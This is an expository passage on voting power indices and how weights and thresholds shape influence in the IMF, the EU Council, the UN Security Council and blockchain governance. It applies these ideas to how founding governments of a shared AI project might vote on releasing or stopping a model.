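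By most accounts, the Council kept passing laws after the 2004 enlargement. The Commission does not send ministers random proposals, so even a very low power to act does not reliably predict deadlock. The stricter rule may still have led the Commission to weaken some proposals and never make others, but those are hard to count.

Albert also asked why every combination of votes should be equally likely. One could instead treat every total of yes votes as equally likely. With 20 voters, the total can be anything from 0 to 20, so a unanimous yes and an even split would each have a probability of 1 in 21. Felsenthal and Machover answer that an even split can happen in 184,756 ways and a unanimous yes in only one, so someone who knew nothing about the voters would be foolish to offer the same odds on both.

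Their answer is less decisive than it looks. Albert's alternative is the assumption behind the Shapley-Shubik index, because giving all voters the same unknown probability of voting yes makes every total equally likely. It may also be more realistic. Twenty members who tossed coins would all vote yes about once in a million votes, but many real councils are routinely unanimous.

Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, thinks Albert confused indices that describe voting rules with indices that describe actual behaviour. Shapley and Shubik, Banzhaf and Coleman all warned that their indices describe only the rules. Shapley and Shubik suggested that the gap between their index and an empirical one could serve as a measure of solidarity or factionalism. An account of who really holds power in the EU should include the partnership between France and Germany, but a constitution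 should not, because it would be arbitrary to give France fewer votes for agreeing with Germany and Britain more for its independence.

Leech adds that the indices do not need to assume that members vote by coin toss. Every member has the right to vote either way, so an assessment of the rules can count each combination of votes once. Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations equally, for example by making voters likely to agree. They accept that rules should not depend on current alliances, but they want the assumptions behind the rules to be right on average.

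Some findings do not depend on this dispute. Most IMF members belong to groups that share a director, who must cast the whole group's votes as a bloc. In Leech's figures from 2003, one group was led by Spain, which had 30,739 votes. Venezuela had 26,841, Mexico had 26,108, and five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. A simple majority within the group was 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large members had more than that, but one large member and all five small ones had at most 40,040, so the five were dummies whatever anyone's preferences were. In five other groups, one country had more than half the votes and was therefore a dictator.

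Estonia was a dummy in the Nordic-Baltic group because its 902 votes could never change the result. But the group filled the director's post by rotation, so even a dummy might get a turn speaking for all eight countries on the IMF's board.

### Budgets, aid and control of companies

A few field studies compare voting power with what members obtain. *What Determines EU Decision Making? Needs, Power or Both?* (Kauppi and Widgrén, 2004) compares each member state's share of EU budget spending with its needs, such as a large farm sector or low incomes, and with its voting power in the Council. It attributes at least 60% of the spending to power, and as much as 90% when the power measures allow for governments that tend to cooperate.

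Dividing a budget is similar to sharing a prize, so this is evidence about P-power. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the voting rules themselves, because governments negotiated both the weights and the largest budget deals, and a state strong enough to win favourable weights may also have been strong enough to win money. Governments also settle the EU's long-term spending plans unanimously, so each has a veto regardless of its number of votes.

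*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) makes a better comparison. Elected members of the UN Security Council serve for two years and then leave, so the paper compares the aid a country received while on the Council with the aid the same country received at other times. Council membership raised aid from the United States by 59% and aid from the UN by 8%. A typical developing country gained about $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in years of major diplomatic events. The increase began around a country's election and ended after its term.

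These dates make it hard to explain the extra aid by a country's size, poverty or long-standing friendship with the United States. But besides voting, a member hears confidential discussions, speaks in debates and may chair the Council for a month. If every member voted by tossing a coin, an elected member would decide the outcome of about one vote in 200, which seems too rare to be worth so much money. The United States may have paid for a large majority to make its policies look legitimate, rather than for the ninth vote needed to pass them. The study shows that governments value a seat, but it does not show whether either index measures a seat's influence correctly.

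In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Leech compared the two main indices in British companies. The Banzhaf index matched what specialists in corporate control believe about large shareholders much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. When all the other shareholders are small, a shareholder with 30% of the votes has nearly all the power on the Banzhaf index but only 43% on the Shapley-Shubik index. Britain's takeover code treats 30% as control and normally requires anyone who reaches it to make an offer for the remaining shares. Petróczy relies on Leech's result in rejecting the Shapley-Shubik index for the IMF.

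The Banzhaf index may be right here even if shareholders don't vote as if by coin toss, as it assumes. Many small shareholders never vote. If they cast less than about 43% of their votes, the shareholder with 30% has a majority of all votes cast and wins however the others vote. To tell whether coin-toss voting or low turnout explains the result, a researcher would need the turnout at each company's meetings as well as its list of shareholders.

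### Bodies that rarely vote

IMF directors and EU ministers rarely split in formal votes, and Intelsat's members were usually unanimous. Members may work out who would win a vote and settle on something close to that result. Or they may agree because they want similar things or expect to need one another's goodwill later, in which case the voting weights hardly matter.

The IMF's procedure supports the first explanation. Under its rules, the chair judges the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position supported by directors with enough votes to carry it, instead of calling a formal vote. The chair therefore has to estimate how a vote would turn out, and a director with 6% of the votes affects that estimate more than one with 2%. An option can also affect a bargain without being used. In the Nottingham experiments, an alliance that rarely formed still raised its members' earnings.

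The World Trade Organization (WTO) fits this explanation less well. It normally decides by consensus, though its rules allow votes by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. Lane and Mæland calculate that if its 146 members at the time had voted at random, a two-thirds majority would have approved about one proposal in 50,000. They conclude that the WTO has produced so many common rules because its members' preferences were similar, and warn that this could change as it takes on more divisive subjects.

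Each WTO member has one vote. If members always reached the consensus that a vote would produce, the United States would have no more influence over trade rules than Lesotho. Large economies can offer or withhold access to their markets, and this probably matters far more in the negotiations than their single votes. Voting weights may shape a consensus strongly in one organisation and hardly at all in another.

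The EU offers a partial test of whether voting rules shape bargaining. A government that stands alone can block a tax law, which needs unanimity, but not a law that needs only a qualified majority. If the rules matter, a lone objector should win more concessions on tax. But governments kept unanimity for tax because they cared so much about it, which may also make them bargain harder over it. A subject that moved from unanimity to majority voting would be a better test, because researchers could compare how lone objectors fared before and after the change.

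### Votes weighted by cryptocurrency

Some blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, let users vote with weights equal to the coins they hold. Researchers can see both the weights and the votes, which they rarely can at a company or the IMF. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies Project Catalyst, which distributes money from the Cardano blockchain to projects that its users propose. Users can approve as many projects as they like, and Catalyst funds those with the most coins behind them until the money runs out.

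The thirteenth round had more than 1,600 proposals. Only about 7,050 of the 61,092 registered addresses voted, fewer than one in eight. The median holding was 3,604 coins and the largest was 182.25 million, about 50,000 times as many. Turnout was much higher when measured in coins. The leading projects often won the votes of 6% to 11% of all registered coins and 10% to 21% of the coins used to vote, which implies that roughly half of all registered coins were used. Large holders were evidently much more likely to vote than small ones.

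The study's own funding from Project Catalyst is an example of a swing. A single holder supplied 92% of the study's votes, and without that holder it would almost certainly have missed the cut-off. The same holder backed three other projects that got nothing because the money had run out. Another project won with more than 500 million votes although the largest holder did not support it.

The last successful projects needed only about 7% of the coins. A holder with that share can fund a project alone but cannot stop others from funding a different one, except by helping to use up the budget. In Coleman's terms, a large holder has great power to initiate action but little power to prevent it.

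Zhang and colleagues applied the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to artificial voters rather than the real ones. They fitted a statistical distribution to the real holdings, drew groups of 30 to 80 voters from it and estimated each voter's power by sampling. Power matched holdings worst when the holdings were very unequal, and the low threshold widened the mismatch. The coin-toss assumption fits this case especially badly. If users voted by coin toss, about half the holdings would support every project, and hardly any project would fall short of 7%. Real users never look at most of the 1,600 proposals. Records of actual votes, such as those on the study's own funding, are therefore better evidence of influence than the simulated measure.

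Even public records can mislead, because one owner can use many addresses and a company can vote with coins that belong to its customers. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Steem among several networks with known risks of a governance takeover, and Steem went through one in 2020. After the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that held a large block of Steem's coins, the network's elected operators froze those coins. Three cryptocurrency exchanges then voted with coins that their customers had deposited, and the operators lost their positions.

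The exchanges could vote with coins their customers owned because the exchanges held them. They withdrew their support after protests, and many users then moved to Hive, a copy of the network that left out the disputed coins. The users who had lost the election could leave fairly easily because anyone could copy the software. A government that left a shared AI project might have to abandon its share of the chips and the model weights, so its threat to leave would be much less convincing.

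### Influence from outside the rules

A list of votes does not show who possesses the system, who can leave or who controls the agenda. Information also matters, because a trustee who learns of a model's release only afterwards cannot vote on it. A member can buy other members' votes, as the United States may have done with aid on the UN Security Council. Staff can refuse to work, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023.

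An analyst can add some of these to the calculation. If one government can reliably buy another's support, the two should count as a single bloc. If a company runs the machines and could refuse an order, it should count as a party with a veto. If three governments with equal votes direct the system by majority, the company scores 40% on the Banzhaf index and each government scores 20%, which puts the company in the same position as the host government in Bostrom's model.

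This works for the power to refuse, which resembles a vote, but not for the power to write proposals or to keep a question from coming up. It also requires judging who would actually refuse. Few people would have counted OpenAI's staff as a party with a veto before November 2023.

Because influence has many sources, researchers cannot attribute every advantage of a powerful member to its votes. The conclusions they can draw depend on which cases they compare.

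| Comparison | What it can show | What may also explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget shares and power indices | Whether states with more voting power receive more | Size, history, skill in negotiation |
| Aid to the same country on and off the Security Council | The value of a seat | Access, information, prestige |
| Shareholders' indices and expert opinion | Which index fits the opinion better | Low turnout among small shareholders |
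| Public votes on a blockchain | Whose votes changed a result | Secret alliances, several addresses with one owner |
| The same body before and after a change of threshold | The effect of the new rule | The events that led members to change it |
| One party's treatment before and after others trade votes | The effect of its voting power | New alliances among the traders |

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in online chat rooms, designed so that vote trading was the main political force. It found that two standard indices reflected voting power, while shares of the votes did not. Because the design removed the other forces, the experiment cannot show how much they matter.

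Of the field designs, the one in the last row of the table comes closest to isolating voting power. In [51; 50, 49, 1], C becomes a dummy if B sells one vote to A, although C keeps the same vote, money and expertise. If A then stops consulting C or offering it anything, the loss of voting power is the likely reason. If A treats C as before, C's influence probably came from something else. Share registers and blockchains record many such trades, and a by-election that moves one seat between two large parties can also make a small party in a parliament a dummy. A sale that gives A full control may also change A's plans, so the clearest cases are those in which C becomes a dummy without anyone becoming a dictator.

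## Choosing weights and thresholds for a stated influence

The designers of a new body can decide how much influence each party should have, then look for weights and a threshold that produce it. This reverses the usual calculation, and researchers call it the inverse problem. The designers might match each member's influence to its share of the costs, or give equal influence to every citizen the members represent. That is a political decision, which they make before doing any mathematics.

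### Adjusting the votes step by step

Leech (2002), in *Power Indices as an Aid to Institutional Design*, describes a method of trial and correction. The designers fix the threshold, guess each party's share of the votes and calculate everyone's power. They then give more votes to parties with too little power and take votes from parties with too much:

new votes = old votes + λ × (target power − actual power)

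The positive number λ sets the size of the corrections. The designers repeat the step until the remaining gaps are small enough to accept.

In the earlier example of an AI laboratory with seven members, one member pays 45% of the costs and the other six share the rest equally. The members want each Banzhaf index to match that member's share of the costs, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. With λ = 1, the method takes three rounds.

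| Round | Largest funder's votes | Its Banzhaf index | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 83.8% | −38.8 points |
| 2 | 6.2% | 14.3% | +30.7 points |
| 3 | 36.9% | 45.5% | Close enough |

The first correction is far too large. With λ = 1/4, the votes would fall to 35.3%, and the method would reach the same result in one step.

Any vote share between 25% and 40% gives the funder the same power, so the members could adopt [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The funder then needs two partners to pass a proposal, and any five of the others can pass one without it. If the members kept votes equal to costs and changed only the threshold, the closest they could get is 41.2%, with a two-thirds threshold. That would also give the funder a veto and make proposals harder to pass. The first solution is politically difficult because a government that pays 45% of the costs would have to accept only a third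 of the votes.

Leech applied the method to the IMF when it had 178 members, to find the votes that would give the United States 17.55% of the power. Under simple majority, it would need only 14.06% of the votes. At the 85% threshold, it would need 69.78%, because the large members' Banzhaf indices are almost equal at that threshold unless their votes are extremely unequal. No single set of votes can give the United States 17.55% of the power under both rules. It would be a dictator on ordinary decisions if it had 69.78% of the votes, and it would lose its veto on the most important ones if it had 14.06%, because the other members' 85.94% would be enough to reach the 85% threshold.

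### Targets that no votes can reach

Power changes in jumps even when votes change gradually, and the jumps are largest in small bodies. For example, three governments might want 50%, 30% and 20% of the power, but whatever votes and threshold they choose, only four Banzhaf distributions are possible, ignoring which government gets which share.

| Possible Banzhaf indices | Total gap from 50/30/20 |
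|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 20 points |
| 33.3% each | 33.3 points |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 40 points |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100 points |

No three-party body can give its members three different levels of power. The closest match is 60/20/20, which the governments would get with 50, 30 and 20 votes and a threshold of 51.

The number of different weighted voting games grows quickly with the number of members. Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, list 8 for three parties, 117 for five, 29,373 for seven and almost a billion for nine. Even so, no game comes close to some targets. For example, two partners might want to split power 75/25 and leave all other stakeholders with none. For bodies of up to 16 members, Kurz and Napel report that every weighted voting game misses this target by more than 37 percentage points on the Banzhaf index, summed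 over all members. On the Shapley-Shubik index, *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) finds a gap of at least 33.3 points for up to 15 voters. The three-member game [51; 50, 49, 1] has exactly that gap, so adding up to a dozen more voters would not reduce it.

A more realistic target comes from a research joint venture in which two partners each pay a third of the costs and three others each pay a ninth. If votes match payments, the body is [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] under simple majority, and each large partner has 28.6% of the power instead of 33.3%. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 gives each of them 36.4%, which is above the target. The game [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] gives each of them 30.4%, and no rule that treats equal contributors equally comes closer to the target.

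Step-by-step correction can also stop at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, even when a very different set of votes would do better. Being certain of the best solution requires checking every possible rule or using a method that rules out large groups of them at once. Kurz and Napel needed two days of computing to find an exact answer for ten members. Diakonikolas and Pavlou (2018), in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games*, prove that the general problem is intractable for both the Banzhaf and the Shapley-Shubik index.

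A lottery would give the three governments exactly the intended influence. They could draw lots before each decision, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let the winner decide alone. Kurz and Napel note that people generally find such rules unsatisfactory, and few governments would let a draw determine who decides whether to release a powerful AI model.

### Changing only the threshold

Petróczy keeps the IMF's votes fixed and varies the threshold. A member's quota determines its votes, how much it must pay in, how much it can normally borrow, and its share when the fund issues new reserve assets. If members changed quotas to correct their voting power, they would have to renegotiate the financial terms as well. Changing the threshold has no such financial consequences.

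Her study, whose first version appeared in 2025, calculates the Banzhaf indices of all 191 members at thresholds from 50% to 87% and compares them with the members' shares of the votes. The best threshold depends slightly on the measure of mismatch. It is 59% for the sum of the gaps in percentage points, and 58% for either the sum of the squared gaps or the largest relative gap. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power and 16.49% of the votes, and no member's power differs from its vote share by more than about 3% of that share.

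A 58% threshold matches power to vote shares more closely, but it allows only 26.2% of all possible coalitions to pass a decision, compared with about half under simple majority. The method also uses the existing vote shares as its standard of fairness. Many developing countries consider their shares too small, and a threshold that matched power to those shares would reproduce the problem. The choice of threshold is also political, since the 85% rule exists to preserve the American veto.

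### Members that represent different populations

When members represent populations, the target might be equal influence for every citizen. Lionel Penrose derived the best-known answer in 1946. Suppose a country has N citizens and each tosses a coin to decide whether to support a proposal. One citizen decides the national result only if all the others split evenly. For large N, the probability of this is about

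√(2 ÷ (πN))

which is roughly 1 in 1,250 for a million citizens and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. The population is 100 times as large, but each citizen's chance is only 10 times smaller.

The country's minister then casts a single vote in an international council. A citizen's influence there is the chance of deciding the national result multiplied by the country's chance of deciding the council's vote. For citizens of every country to have equal influence, the country of 100 million needs ten times the voting power of the country of one million. In general, a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population. The United States has about 65 times as many people as New Zealand, so it should have about eight times the voting power.

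This rule specifies power, and designers still have to find votes that produce it. In 2004, the mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński and the physicist Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed giving each EU state votes in proportion to the square root of its population and then choosing a threshold at which power matches votes. If the w's are the states' shares of the votes, the threshold is about

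½ × (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

If many states each vote by tossing a coin, the possible totals in favour form a bell curve centred on 50%. A state's chance of a swing is the area under this curve in a strip around the threshold, and the strip is as wide as the state's share of the votes. Where the curve is nearly straight, that area is the strip's width times its height, so power is proportional to votes. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, so the formula sets the threshold there.

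In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski put the best threshold at 61.4% for the 27 states that made up the EU from 2007, including Britain. The table compares this result with the rule the EU later adopted, which requires 55% of states and 65% of the population.

| State | Population (millions) | Votes, square-root plan | Banzhaf index, square-root plan | Banzhaf index, 55%/65% rule |
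|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.5 | 9.55% | 9.54% | 11.87% |
| Spain | 41.6 | 6.78% | 6.79% | 6.37% |
| Greece | 11.0 | 3.49% | 3.49% | 2.88% |
| Malta | 0.4 | 0.66% | 0.66% | 1.58% |

The 55%/65% rule favours the largest and smallest states over those in between. The press named the square-root alternative the Jagiellonian compromise, because it gave the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice but less than the Treaty of Lisbon. The EU did not adopt it, but some smaller organisations, such as the International Genetics Federation, have used square-root votes.

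The method needs many members to be accurate. Kurz and Napel found that with the 27 EU states of 2011 it missed the target by a total of 0.06 percentage points. With the Common Market's six states it missed by 9.1 points, and even the best possible rule missed by 5.2. The method also needs suitable voting weights to start with. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, tried to make the Nice and Lisbon rules match the square-root law by changing only their thresholds, but both remained far from it.

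The main objection is that votes in real elections do not behave like independent coin tosses, as Gelman and colleagues showed. If a shared mood makes every level of public support equally likely, a citizen's chance of deciding the result is proportional to 1/N instead of 1/√N. Power should then be proportional to population. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, also considers a country in which one side always has about two thirds of the vote. A single citizen there has practically no chance of deciding anything, so equalising that chance is a poor goal.

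Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, reply that the links between voters differ from one issue to the next and change over time, so a rule meant to last should not rely on them. They also give an example against votes in proportion to population. If 30 million Italians outvote the other 29 million, Italy's minister votes on behalf of all 59 million. With tiny Malta's help, Italy can defeat Spain even if all 43 million Spaniards disagree. But Italy and Malta would also defeat Spain under square-root votes, by about 8.3 to 6.6. The square-root rule reduces such distortions only on average, and only if opinion within countries is usually divided.

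Grimmett accepts square-root votes for lack of a better proposal but questions the special threshold. Under a simple majority, every state's power would still be within 5% of its target, and each state would decide outcomes far more often (Germany 36% of the time instead of 21%). He concludes that politicians should choose the threshold.

Targets other than equal influence are also defensible. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) looks for voting weights that keep a council's decisions as close as possible, on average, to those of a referendum of everyone. Another aim is to satisfy as many people as possible. According to work that Petróczy reviews, this requires votes proportional to the square root of population if opinions within a country are unrelated, and proportional to population if everyone in a country agrees. An AI project would also face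 the problem that its largest funders or chip suppliers might not have the largest populations.

### Power to block and power to act

Raising the threshold usually makes it easier for a party to stop a decision and harder for the body to make one. The Coleman measures for nine founders with one vote each are as follows.

| Votes needed | Body's power to act | Each founder's power to prevent | Each founder's power to initiate |
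|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 43.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 9.0% | 60.9% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold can take away a party's power to block when votes are unequal. In [5; 4, 2, 1], the smallest party is essential to one of the three winning coalitions. At a threshold of 6 it becomes a dummy, and at 7 it has a veto.

A voting body can sometimes become more decisive with little change in its members' relative power. Petróczy and Csató varied both of the EU Council's thresholds and found combinations that raise the share of winning coalitions from 13.2% to 20.8% while changing no state's Shapley-Shubik index by more than 3.5% of its value. If changes of up to 5.5% are acceptable, the share can reach 30.1%.

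Which power matters more for an AI system depends on whether the decision is to start it, continue it or stop it. The argument for a high threshold for starting is that a mistaken release may be irreversible, while a delayed one can usually go ahead later. A high threshold also protects partners who would share the harm but could not prevent it on their own. But delay can be dangerous if a less careful rival is about to release a similar system, or if the new model would help defend against attacks. The same threshold might also block stricter safety rules. The EU Council kept passing laws despite a low power to act, but officials may not have as much time to prepare acceptable proposals in an AI emergency.

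When founders vote on whether a model keeps running, the default matters as much as the threshold. If six of nine founding governments must renew consent every month, any four can stop the model by withholding consent. If the model runs until six vote to stop it, any four can keep it running. Requiring renewal is safer when the governments may fail to notice a danger or agree on a response. But if hospitals and power grids depend on the model, it also lets four governments threaten an outage to win concessions on something else.

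The power to initiate is what matters for stopping a system. The founders could require six votes to start a system and only four to stop it. Each founder would then have 43.1% of the power to initiate a shutdown and 14.7% of the power to prevent one, the reverse of the figures for starting. If six founders had approved the launch, the three opponents would need only one supporter to switch sides. Critics could object that researchers and customers cannot plan around a system that so few founders can switch off. Making a system easier to stop than to start is most attractive when a shutdown would do little harm and no rival is close to catching up.

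### When members join, leave, merge or trade votes

A body that matches its target influence when it opens can be far from it a year later if its membership changes. If the EU gained one member, a proposal would need support from 16 states instead of 15, which would shift power from large states to small ones. Petróczy and Csató cite a calculation that Turkey's entry would reduce the voting power of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain by almost 20%.

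When one party leaves and the threshold stays fixed, another party can gain a veto. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give the example [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], in which nobody has a veto. If one of the parties with 3 votes leaves and the threshold stays at 8, the other gains a veto, because the remaining parties have only 7 votes without it. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure of each party with 2 votes falls from 1/4 to 3/16. If the charter had instead set the threshold at 8/13 of all votes, it would have fallen to 7 and nobody would have gained a veto.

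A merger can reduce the combined power of the companies that merge. If four companies must all agree, each has a quarter of the power. When two of them merge, the new company has one of three vetoes and a third of the power, less than the half the two held before. Under majority rule, a merger can instead increase their power. If two of three equal companies merge, the new company is a dictator, able to decide every vote alone.

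A sale of shares can hurt an owner who takes no part in it. Suppose A, B and C hold 40%, 30% and 30% of a company and major decisions need 67%. A has a veto and can pass a decision with either B or C. If A sells 4 points to B, the shares become 36, 34 and 30. A and C together now have only 66%, so B gains a veto and C becomes a dummy. If A sells 3 more points to B, the shares become 33, 37 and 30. B and C can now pass decisions together, so A loses its veto and C has influence again.

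Charters can limit such surprises by requiring members to approve share transfers, treating allied owners as one party, or tying the threshold to the largest member's votes, as Intelsat did. None of these measures keeps every member's power constant. Petróczy cites a proof by Fischer and Schotter (1978) that, with seven or more voters, there is always a redistribution that would give a member fewer votes but more power.

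Predicting the effect of one proposed change is much easier than finding the change that best serves a particular member. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik...*, study a member who can admit a limited number of candidates and wants to raise, lower or preserve someone's power. They prove that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP. Solving it combines a search through the possible groups of newcomers with a count of coalitions for each group. In a later paper, they prove the same for removing members to lower or preserve a party's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. They suggest that this difficulty offers some protection against manipulation.

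The difficulty of calculating influence would offer almost no protection against manipulation in a small AI project. The proofs of that difficulty concern the hardest cases as bodies grow without limit. With nine founders and ten candidates, there are 1,024 ways to choose the newcomers and about 30 million coalitions to check in total. An ordinary computer can check them all in seconds. Any founder could therefore work out which candidates would strengthen its position before the talks on admitting them began.
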